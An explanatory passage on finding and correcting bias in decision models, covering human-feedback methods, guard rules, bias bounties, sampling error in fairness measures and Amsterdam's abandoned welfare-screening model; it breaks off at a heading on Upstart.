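Heidrich and colleagues tested FairCaipi for 100 rounds on the German credit data, with a simulated user who always knew the right answer. The user corrected about 35 predictions and 30 explanations. The selection-rate gap between men and women fell from 8.9 to 4.5 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 73% to 76%, or about nine more correct predictions among the 300 test applicants. An automatic method called reweighing, which gives some training cases more weight than others, eliminated the selection-rate gap. But it widened the gap in wrongful refusals from 5.1 to 12.4 points, while FairCaipi narrowed it to 3.0.

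The rounds also added 100 correctly labelled cases to the training data, which may explain some of the improvement. A more basic problem is that the "women" in this experiment include an unknown number of single men, because of the coding error in the credit data. The method would not help with the loan model, which has no column for group membership. Heidrich and colleagues expect their method to miss bias that works through proxies.

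*Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) collected feedback from real people, though not from experts. In the first study, 58 people with no background in AI spent 20 minutes reviewing a model's decisions on loan applications. They marked decisions as fair or unfair and could change how much each attribute should count, but they did not see how their feedback affected the model. In the second, 66 people each had their own copy of a model, which was retrained after every answer, and they saw how its accuracy and two measures of fairness had changed.

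The researchers then pooled everyone's feedback from each study to retrain a single model. The results below are for the simplest version they used in both studies, in which they reversed every decision someone had marked as unfair and added it to the training data. The selection-rate ratios compare the groups with the lowest and highest acceptance rates.

| | Study 1, before | Study 1, after | Study 2, before | Study 2, after |
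|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Ratio by sex | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Ratio by marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Ratio by age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

In the first study, all three ratios improved slightly, but accuracy fell. In the second, the model became less accurate and its decisions became less equal by sex and age, even though the participants could watch the measures. When the researchers also used the participants' changes to the importance of attributes, the ratio fell to 0.78 by sex and 0.53 by age, and accuracy fell to 68.0%. The second study tested the models on only 1,000 applications, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

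Pooling itself seems to have caused some of the harm. Taka and colleagues measured the average odds difference, which averages the gaps between groups in wrongful refusals and in wrongful grants. For age, it improved from 0.34 to an average of 0.32 in the participants' own models, but worsened to 0.39 in the pooled model. Many people had judged the same applications, so the pooled training data contained repeated cases, sometimes with conflicting answers.

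Many participants also had a different idea of fairness from the one in the table. In the first study, the attribute most people wanted to change was car ownership, which they thought should count for less. They wanted income and home ownership to count for much more. Taka and colleagues suspect they were thinking about whether applicants could afford the loan. In the second study, 31 of the 66 said that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them, and 25 said that protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged.

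A verdict on a single case also leaves out the reason for it. For example, someone may object to the refusal of a young renter because the applicant has a high income. The algorithm receives only the reversed decision, and could learn from it to favour young people, renters or high earners. A reviewer who edits a rule specifies which of these attributes should affect the decision. This is a good argument for asking experts about rules, although nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of feedback directly.

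### Guard rules around an unchanged model

Organisations that cannot change their model, perhaps because they bought it from another company, can still put a guard rule in front of it. If an applicant meets the rule's conditions, the system withholds the automatic decision and passes the case to a person. This is also useful when reviewers agree that a rule is suspect but disagree about the right decision.

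In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) generate guard rules automatically. Their program, Remi, copies each person's record, changes the protected attribute in the copy, and runs the model on both. If the two decisions differ, it counts the case as discriminatory. It then trains a decision tree to predict which cases are discriminatory and uses the tree's rules as guards.

In a simple program for predicting reoffending, Remi found that changing a defendant's sex changed the decision for 206 of 6,908 people. All 206 were under 21 and had at most three prior offences. Using those two conditions as a guard rule stopped every discriminatory decision and blocked no others.

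Neural networks were harder to correct. Across 20 of them, the guards cut discriminatory decisions by about 40% to 70%. Akash and colleagues also report reductions of up to 95% with other search tools, but those tools initially found more discriminatory cases. In one network, the number fell from 7,173 to 4,111 (43%) with one tool and from 38,049 to 4,294 (89%) with another, so the larger percentage reduction still left slightly more discriminatory decisions.

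The guards also blocked harmless cases. In the network where discriminatory decisions fell from 7,173 to 4,111, the guards stopped 3,062 discriminatory decisions and 1,323 others. An organisation would have to pay people to decide all of these cases. The guards would also be hard for an expert to check, since Remi produced more than 400 rules for each network the researchers examined, and a typical rule had 14 or more conditions.

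In these reductions, a discriminatory decision counts as prevented when the system withholds it. No one tested what human decision-makers would do with those cases, and they might be just as unfair. In the loan example, a guard on Rule 2 would send 50 people from group A and 150 from group B to a loan officer. Even if the officer treated them all fairly, people in B would wait for a human decision three times as often.

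Remi would not find Rule 2 on its own, because changing an applicant's group has no effect on a model that doesn't use it. Someone would first have to specify how group membership affects renting and length of stay. Akash and colleagues did something similar in a simulated hiring program, where ethnicity affected the rank of an applicant's college. The guards reduced the discriminatory cases from 2,250 to 2, but also blocked 2,670 harmless ones.

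### Cost, side effects and undoing a change

The methods differ most in what happens when an edit turns out to be a mistake.

| Alteration | Cost | Possible side effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a rule or keep one branch | Very low | Loss of valid information | Restore the rule or branch |
| Regrow a branch | A short training run and another look at the new rules | New splits on proxies or other protected attributes | Restore the old branch |
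| Change a threshold or weight | Finding evidence for the new value | No effect, or a sudden large one | Restore the old number |
| Force a curve to run one way | Very low | Loss of a real rise or fall | Restore the old curve |
| Relabel and retrain | A training run and a full new test | Changes to unrelated decisions | Return to a saved copy of the model |
| Add a guard rule | Staff time for every withheld case | Delays, and harmless cases blocked | Switch the rule off |

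Retraining can make a model more discriminatory and much less accurate. As a comparison for Remi, Akash and colleagues retrained the same 20 networks on discriminatory cases that one of the search tools had found. The number of discriminatory cases rose in 15 of them, and one network's accuracy fell from 89% to 15%. Käppel and colleagues had much better results with fine-tuning, perhaps because they changed answers only where an edit required it, but they also had artificial data and perfect reviewers. A practitioner who can edit the model directly should probably do that before trying to retrain it.

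Retraining also makes it difficult to undo one change out of several. If reviewers change three rules in a readable model and later regret the first change, they can restore the original rule and keep the other two changes. A retrained network has no separate part for each change, so the practitioner has to go back to the copy from before the first change and retrain it with the other two.

GAM Changer saves every edit with the time and a note of the reason, and lets users return to any earlier version. Users have to confirm each edit before they can save the final model. These features don't reverse decisions that an organisation has already made while a bad edit was in use, so the organisation should keep a list of the people affected and reconsider their cases.

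### Using the same tools to add bias

Anyone who can use these methods to remove bias can also use them to add it. A loan officer could extend Rule 2 from under two years at an address to under three and justify the change as caution. If the rule then applied to another 20 people in group A and 60 in group B, the selection-rate gap would grow from 20 to 28 points. A guard rule can also do harm if it sends one group's applications to an office with a long backlog.

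The GAM Changer paper warns that the tool's safeguards cannot stop users from adding bias or deliberately manipulating predictions. One of the seven data scientists in its study had the same concern: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." Taka and colleagues note that some people may give bad feedback on purpose, and that they are hard to identify because whether feedback is bad depends on the measure of fairness. Someone who lowers the ratio by age may be sabotaging the model, or may sincerely think that income should matter more.

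Deliberate bias is easier to find in an edited rule than in a retrained model. An auditor can compare the old and new versions of Rule 2 and ask who changed two years to three. If someone instead reverses a few hundred decisions among 70,000 training cases, the retrained model has no single line that shows the change. An organisation that relabels data should therefore keep the original labels and record who changed each one and why. It should also require a second person to approve any edit, after seeing how many decisions the edit changes in each group.

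## Measuring again after each round, and knowing when to stop

After each change, the practitioner runs the new model on a set of test cases and measures its decisions again to help the reviewers judge whether the change worked. However, chance alone can move the figures by several points, and the figures become less reliable each time someone reuses the same test cases.

### Two rounds on the loan model

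In the loan example, deleting Rule 2 (renting with under two years at the address) closes the gap between groups A and B but somewhat lowers accuracy. The bank wants to lose less accuracy, so in round one the practitioner instead removes the column for time at the address and retrains the model.

The learning algorithm keeps Rule 1 (missed payments) and replaces Rule 2 with one that refuses applicants from certain postcodes. The new rule refuses 20 people in group A and 110 in group B. The selection-rate ratio rises from 0.71 to 0.76, but only because the new rule refuses fewer people than Rule 2 did. The postcode rule is also a stronger proxy, since 85% of the people it refuses belong to B, compared with 75% under Rule 2.

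In round two, the reviewers ask what both rules were detecting. The lenders among them suspect it was applicants who can barely afford the loan. The bank's forms record each applicant's income and the size of the instalments, but nobody had added the ratio of the two to the training data. The practitioner now includes it and replaces the postcode rule with one that refuses applicants whose instalments would take too much of their income. This rule refuses 60 people in A and 80 in B.

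| | Original model | Rule 2 deleted | Round one: postcode | Round two: instalments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants in A | 70% | 80% | 76% | 68% |
| Grants in B | 50% | 80% | 58% | 64% |
| Selection-rate gap (points) | 20 | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 72% | 74% | 74.8% |

The lenders contributed a new column, which retraining on the old data could not have supplied. The remaining gap of four points is no larger than the gap a perfect model would have. The change does have a downside for group A, since the bank now refuses ten more of its members than it did originally.

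### How much of a change is chance

The bank measured these rates on 1,000 applicants, and another 1,000 would have given slightly different ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Fairness-Adaptive Classification Trees* (2024) notes that people often overlook this sampling error when they measure fairness. For grant rates $P_A$ and $P_B$ in groups of $n_A$ and $n_B$ people, the standard error of the gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{P_A(1-P_A)}{n_A} + \frac{P_B(1-P_B)}{n_B}}$$

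For the original model, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/500 + 0.25/500}$, or about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so the true gap probably lies between 14 and 26 points. After round two, the interval runs from about −2 to 10 points, so the bank can't rule out that the gap has disappeared, or that it is still 10 points.

The fall from 20 to 18 points in round one could easily be chance. The standard error of the change is between 1.6 and 3.6 points. Because the bank tested both models on the same people, the exact figure depends on how many applicants both Rule 2 and the postcode rule refuse. The fall from 18 to 4 points in round two is at least four standard errors. To measure a gap with a standard error of one point, the bank would need about 4,600 test applicants in each group.

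The ratio has a sampling error too, and *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) derives its distribution for large samples. The 95% interval is about 0.64 to 0.79 for the original model, 0.70 to 0.83 after round one and 0.86 to 1.03 after round two. Even allowing for sampling error, the original model falls short of four-fifths and the final one exceeds it. The result after round one is inconclusive because the interval includes four-fifths.

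### Testing on the same people again and again

These intervals assume that the bank tests a model once. Suppose it tries 20 alterations that all leave a true gap of 10 points, and picks the one with the smallest measured gap. If the measurement errors are independent, with a standard error of three points, the chosen alteration will show a gap of about 4.4 points on average. The effect is smaller when every test uses the same applicants, because the errors are then correlated, but the measured gap of the chosen alteration will still tend to be smaller than its true gap.

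The problem is harder to correct in a review because each alteration depends on the last result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that the usual ways of allowing for many tests require statisticians to know the full list before seeing any results, so they don't work if the results determine what is tested next. The paper's examples of reusing a test set in this way include checks on whether to stop and decisions an analyst makes between tests, both of which are part of a review.

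The simplest remedy is to use new test cases in every round, but this needs a lot of data. If the bank split its 1,000 applicants into five batches, each would have about 100 people per group, and the standard error of the original gap would rise from three points to nearly seven.

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable test set instead. A program called Thresholdout guards it and answers questions as follows:

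1. The practitioner calculates a figure on the training data, such as the share of all applicants who belong to B and get a refusal.
2. The program calculates the same figure on the test set, which the practitioner can't see.
3. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point plus or minus some random noise, the program returns the training figure. The practitioner learns only that the two roughly agree.
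4. If they differ by more, the program returns the test figure with some noise added and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The practitioner learns so little about the particular people in the test set that it is hard to fit a model to them, even by accident. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe questions can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as few of those questions reveal a mismatch.

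The proof is of little use to a bank with 1,000 test applicants. If the bank wanted 20 figures, all accurate to within five points with 95% confidence, and set a limit of five mismatches, the paper's formula would require a test set of about 23 million people. The formula covers the worst case, so the method may work with far less data, but the bank would have no guarantee that it does.

A bank of this size would do better to set aside part of its test data and use it only once, after the last round. In earlier rounds, it can tell the reviewers whether a model passed and not the exact gap, since a yes or no reveals less about the test set. Dwork and colleagues also analyse a version of this.

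### A group can lose while the average improves

Round two raised the grant rate in B from 50% to 64%, but some members of B may be worse off. Suppose B consists of 250 women and 250 men, and Rule 1 refuses 50 of each. The women tend to stay longer at one address, so Rule 2 refused only 35 of them and 115 of the men. They also have lower incomes, so the instalment rule refuses 60 of them and only 20 of the men. The grant rate for men in B has risen from 34% to 72%, while the rate for women in B has fallen from 66% to 56%. A bank that compared only A with B would not see this. (Amsterdam's welfare model, in the next section, is a real case in which bias shifted between groups.)

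Automatic corrections have similar side effects. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) finds that methods aimed at one protected attribute often make a model less fair for others. One method balances the training data for a single attribute, such as sex, which can leave it less balanced for another, such as race. The harm was smaller when the two attributes were more positively correlated.

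Checking every combination of attributes is rarely possible. Five attributes with two values each define 242 groups, according to a formula in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018), and 32 of those groups specify all five attributes. If 1,000 applicants were spread evenly over those 32, each group would have about 31 people, and its grant rate could have a standard error of nine percentage points. Resampling the data to estimate the uncertainty doesn't solve this, because such estimates are unreliable for extremely small groups, according to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025). If the bank tested all 242 groups at the usual 5% level, about 12 would look different by chance alone.

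The reviewers should therefore name the groups they are worried about before they see the results. They should also consider whether pooling decisions could hide a problem. Fortune (2026) reports on a study of hiring algorithms in which about 26% of Black applicants' applications, nearly 40,000, were for positions with discriminatory outcomes under federal guidelines. Combining the positions into occupation groups hid this. A bank could make the same mistake by combining car loans with mortgages.

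### The bias bounty algorithm

Software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws, and a bias bounty does the same for unfairness in a model. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, designed a way to check such reports automatically and repair the model without undoing earlier repairs. It works as follows:

1. A participant, who could be one of the bank's reviewers, submits a pair $(g, h)$. Here $g$ is a rule that picks out a group, and $h$ is a model that supposedly makes fewer errors on that group than the current model $f$.
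2. The program checks the claim on test data that participants can't see. It calculates $\mu$, the group's share of all cases, and $\Delta$, how far the group's error rate would fall if $h$ replaced $f$. It accepts the pair if $\mu\Delta \ge \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest overall improvement worth making.
3. After accepting a pair, the program uses $h$ for members of the group and $f$ for everyone else.
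4. The program then checks every group from earlier accepted pairs. If an earlier version of the model was better for one of them by enough to pass the same test, the program sends that group's members back to the earlier version. This repair can harm another group, so the program repeats the check until no group needs a repair.

Participants have to submit a better model because some errors, such as face recognition failures on blurry photographs, can't be corrected. They also have to submit a rule for the group, not just a list of wrong decisions, so that the program can test it on new people. Otherwise, someone could collect a bounty for hand-picked errors.

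Suppose 80 of the 1,000 loan applicants are self-employed. The current model is wrong about 32 of them (40%), and a reviewer submits a model that is wrong about 20 (25%). Then $\mu\Delta = 0.08 \times 0.15 = 0.012$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the program accepts the pair, and the bank makes 12 fewer errors per 1,000 applicants.

The number of updates has a limit, and the proof is short. An update changes decisions only inside the group, so the overall error rate $L$ falls by exactly $\mu\Delta$:

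$$L(f_{\text{new}}) = L(f) - \mu\Delta \le L(f) - \varepsilon$$

If the error rate starts at $L_0$, it is at most $L_0 - T\varepsilon$ after $T$ updates. It can't be negative, so

$$T \le \frac{L_0}{\varepsilon} \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Repairs count towards this limit because they have to pass the same test. After round two, the loan model has an error rate of 25.2%, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it could go through at most 25 updates and repairs.

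This proof assumes that the program uses the true values of $\mu$ and $\Delta$. With a finite test set, it accepts pairs whose measured improvement is at least $3\varepsilon/4$. Globus-Harris and colleagues show that each accepted pair then very probably brings a true improvement of at least $\varepsilon/2$, so the limit becomes $2/\varepsilon$. The required test set grows very slowly with the number of submissions but very quickly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For 1,000 submissions, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 5.5 million people.

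### What the algorithm guarantees

With enough test data, the overall error rate falls with every update, and the error rate for any group already identified rises by at most a small amount. When submissions stop, either the model is close to the best possible or nobody taking part can find a way to improve it. If the bank pays in proportion to the improvement, it also knows the most it could owe.

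However, the algorithm counts errors and does not try to equalise selection rates. Suppose the bank deletes Rule 2 and then opens a bounty. Someone submits renters with under two years at the address as the group, and "refuse" as the better model. Of these 200 people, 120 would default, so granting all the loans is wrong 60% of the time and refusing them all is wrong 40%. The pair scores $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, which exceeds $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so the program accepts it. The bank has then paid a bounty that restores Rule 2 and the 20-point gap. To prevent this, the bank would need to have reviewers approve each pair or add a test for the gap.

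Small groups get little help. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a group that makes up 2% of applicants needs a model that cuts its error rate by at least 50 percentage points, and a group smaller than 1% can never qualify.

A group also has no protection until someone names it. In an experiment with census data from Oregon, Globus-Harris and colleagues submitted demographic groups one after another. The error rate for Native Americans and related groups rose significantly after updates for young and middle-aged people, because nobody had yet submitted a model for Native Americans or the related groups. The order of submissions mattered too. On employment data from New York, two orders gave overall error rates that differed by only 0.04 percentage points, but the error rates for Black people differed by 6.5 points.

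Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that their method can't correct a dataset that represents a group badly or lacks the facts needed to judge it. A bounty on the bank's original data could not have produced the instalment rule, but it might have suggested that something was missing, since a group whose error rate stays high despite many attempts to lower it probably needs better data.

### Trials and later work

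Most of the evidence from trials comes from students. In 2022, Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified version with 83 undergraduates in 36 teams. One of the most successful teams cut its model's error rate from 28.0% to 17.0% with two updates, which gave men and women separate models. Its next 13 updates lowered the rate only to 16.7%. Some of that last improvement may not be real, because the trial did not protect against overuse of the test data.

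A larger trial followed in 2023, described in *Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024). In it, 139 students in 45 teams spent about a month improving a shared model that predicted income. They made 6,914 submissions, but one team sent 3,137 with an automated search and blocked the queue for everyone else. The shared model accepted only 20. Without that team's submissions, updates based on groups that students chose by hand succeeded 25.8% of the time, compared with 13.6% for groups that an algorithm found.

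This suggests that human judgement helps to find a model's weak points, although the teams chose their own methods, so it isn't a controlled comparison. The combined result had an error only about 0.01% lower than the best single team's model. The students were also predicting actual incomes, so a model could make fewer errors about women by predicting their lower pay more accurately, which does nothing to raise that pay.

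The organisers found it hard to choose the threshold $\varepsilon$. When they replayed the competition with a higher threshold, the final model was less accurate, and with a lower one it overfitted the test data. They recommend trying several values before a competition starts and limiting how many submissions a team can make each day.

Organisations have run few bias bounties of any kind. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) covers programmes up to November 2024 and found five, all short contests run by American organisations. Where the total prize money was public, it ranged from $7,000 to $24,000 per contest. The survey lists the algorithm of Globus-Harris and colleagues only among research proposals. In Twitter's 2021 contest, human judges scored written reports and gave more points for harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League,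 a group that campaigns against biased AI, objected that this discouraged people from looking for harm to small groups. The test $\mu\Delta \ge \varepsilon$ has the same drawback.

Theorists have since studied how much data such methods need. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) shows that a group's error can shrink roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training cases from that group, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{N}$. Four times as much data would cut the error to a quarter instead of a half. But this requires that some model could classify every member of the group correctly. Lenders can't expect that, because one of two people with identical applications may repay while the other has bad luck and defaults.

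### When outcomes are missing or biased

A real bank could not calculate the accuracy figures in the loan example, because it only sees whether people repay if it lends to them. The original model grants 600 loans, and borrowers repay 520 of them. The bank doesn't know whether the other 400 applicants would have repaid, so the model's accuracy could be anything from 52% to 92%. As far as the bank can tell, deleting Rule 2 could lower accuracy by as much as 20 points, if everyone the rule covers would default, or raise it by as much as 20 points, if they would all repay.

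Guessing the missing outcomes can make the accuracy estimate worse. If the bank counts every refused applicant as a defaulter, all 400 refusals look correct and the original model scores 92%. The model without Rule 2 scores 72%, so the deletion appears to lower accuracy by 20 points when it actually lowers it by four. A similar error occurs when the records contain past decisions instead of outcomes, as in Käppel and colleagues' cancer-screening experiment.

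The bank can still measure selection rates, which don't depend on outcomes. It can also compare default rates among the people it lent to. In the example, 17% of borrowers in A default, compared with 8% in B, which suggests that the model applies a stricter standard to B. This isn't proof, because the average borrower may differ from the borderline applicants whom a change in the rules would affect.

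To find out more, the bank would have to lend to some of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose it lends to 50 of the 200 people under Rule 2, chosen at random. About 30 would default, and the estimated default rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The bank would pay a lot for a rough estimate, but it could spread the cost over several years and use the results in every later review.

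Recorded outcomes can also be biased. If staff give borrowers in A more time to catch up before recording a default, B will look riskier than it is. Lending to more people would not fix this, and a bias bounty would reward participants for predicting the biased records. Reviewers who know how the bank records defaults have the best chance of noticing the bias, just as clinicians helped reveal what the intensive-care records left out about breathing tubes.

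### When to stop

Käppel and colleagues leave the decision to stop entirely to the reviewers. At the bank, reviewers who took the postcode rule for ordinary prudence would then have stopped after round one, with a ratio of 0.76. The bank should therefore also require the measurements to meet a target before the reviews stop.

The bank should set the target before the first round, because otherwise it could stop at a lucky result. For example, it could require that the whole 95% interval for the ratio lie above 0.8, and that the grant rate fall by no more than five points for any group on the reviewers' list. Round two meets the first condition but not the second, because the grant rate for women in B fell by ten points. The reviewers would need a third round to look at how the instalment rule treats these women.

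When people know the target, they may work towards the measure and neglect what it stands for. In a contest for fair detectors of AI-generated faces, for example, the most successful teams prioritised the fairness measures in ways that exposed basic flaws in the evaluation, according to AlphaGalileo's *Fairness or folly*. A final check on locked-away data can't correct a badly chosen measure, so the reviewers should also read the final rules.

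Another approach is to stop when further improvement is unlikely to be worth its cost. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, apply this to retraining. Training the same kind of model again with different random choices can give a similar accuracy but a different selection-rate gap, so a bank could retrain many times and keep the fairest result. Suppose the smallest gap after $t$ models is $u$. The expected gain from one more model is the chance that it beats $u$ multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The improvement can't exceed $u$, because the gap can't fall below zero. Hays and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chance never exceeds

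$$\bar p_t = 1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

for any $t$ above 1. The bank can stop once $u\,\bar p_t$ falls below the smallest expected gain that would justify training another model.

If the smallest gap so far is four points and $\delta$ is 5%, the expected gain is at most 1.8 points after 10 models, 0.45 after 60 and 0.2 after 160. This limit is cautious because it allows for the next improvement removing the gap completely. On public data about credit, employment and mortgages, Hays and colleagues found that the actual gain from another model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. They suggest that a company could use the calculation to show a court or its own compliance staff that it had searched for long enough.

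The formula assumes that every model is an independent result of the same random procedure. Rounds of review don't fit this assumption, because each one builds on the last and adding a single column can help more than retraining the model a hundred times. A bank could use the formula to limit retraining within a round, but it has to decide separately how many rounds to pay for. It should also decide in advance what to do if the last of those rounds misses the target. Otherwise it may deploy the final version simply because it has already spent the money.

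## Two reviews in practice: Amsterdam's welfare model and Upstart's lending model

Amsterdam's city government and the American lending company Upstart each let outsiders examine a model that affects real applicants. Amsterdam corrected its model after a first test, but the correction failed in live use and the city abandoned the model. The outsiders who examined Upstart's model found a fairer alternative, but they and the company could not agree on how much loss of accuracy was reasonable.

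### Who reviewed Amsterdam's model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigating. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases they investigated. They also expected to save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

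Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model whose curves people can edit one by one in GAM Changer. It used 15 attributes, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The training data were 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that more than half of these were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. It also notes that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

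The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, did not. The council's comments led the city to use fewer attributes and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Satisfying a measure of equality between groups could not resolve that objection, because a model can treat all groups alike and still put too many people under suspicion.

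The readable model would have allowed a more detailed review. Someone looking at the curve for the number of addresses, for example, could have asked whether recent immigrants move more often. The city instead corrected the model through its training data.

### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on about a year of past applications. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. To measure fairness, the city divided the number of people wrongly flagged in each group by the total number in the group. It chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

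| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people who needed no investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. In the last row, the disparity is reversed, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

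The city's measure made the difference look smaller because it divided by everyone in the group, including people the model was right to flag. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants needed investigation. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch figure to 13.7% to match the Dutch figure, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who needed none.

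The model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the analysts reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed investigation and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. Suppose the records contain 100 people from each group, and 60 of the non-Western applicants and 40 of the Western applicants needed investigation. The 60 non-Western applicants who needed investigation and the 60 Western applicants who did not would each get a weight of 0.83, and everyone else would get 1.25, so each of the four subgroups would count as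 50 people. The reweighted data then has no overall link between nationality and the label for the learning algorithm to reproduce through other attributes.

In tests, this removed most of the difference by nationality. The city also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look. But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the difference between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The difference by nationality in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned in a letter that the model could still discriminate against women with a migration background even if it treated migrants fairly on average.

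### What the live pilot showed

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether an application the model had flagged needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third decided on the benefit. The city also wrote instructions and trained staff to prevent automation bias.

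The direction of the bias reversed:

| | Nationality with more wrong flags | Sex with more wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the cases in the model's training data needed investigation, so it greatly overestimated how many new cases would. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

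Some of the difference may be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 18.3%. The standard error of that 3.3-point gap would be 1.9 points, which is too large to rule out no difference.

Bias among the investigators is another possible cause. A flag counted as wrong when city staff found nothing to investigate. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags on those applicants would count as wrong, whether a caseworker or a model had raised them. That could explain why the pilot produced the same pattern as the caseworkers had. This is a guess, but the city could have tested it by having a second investigator recheck some cases without seeing names or nationalities.

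Sources also disagree about how the model was compared with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city says that staff checked applications after the model flagged them, which fits the Lighthouse Reports account better. If that account is right, the finding that the model did no better than caseworkers rests on the caseworkers' earlier results with other applicants.

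Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals for each group. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers, which largely matched the city's internal reports.

### Why Amsterdam stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Members of the project team had wanted about another year to test and refine the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

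Caseworkers went back to screening applicants, although the city had already found their decisions to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that going back to a biased process was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, pointed out that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. Stopping a biased model makes decisions fairer only if its replacement is less biased, and the pilot could not show that the caseworkers were less biased than the model.

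In January 2024, soon after the model ended, the city council abolished the Participation Council because an evaluation had found that the participation system was not working properly, according to the municipality's published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Under the decision, the city will consult organisations that represent benefit recipients while it prepares a new system. The decision does not mention Smart Check.

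Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in March 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. But it still includes the claims from before the pilot that the model judges applications better than staff and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

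### What Upstart's monitor could inspect

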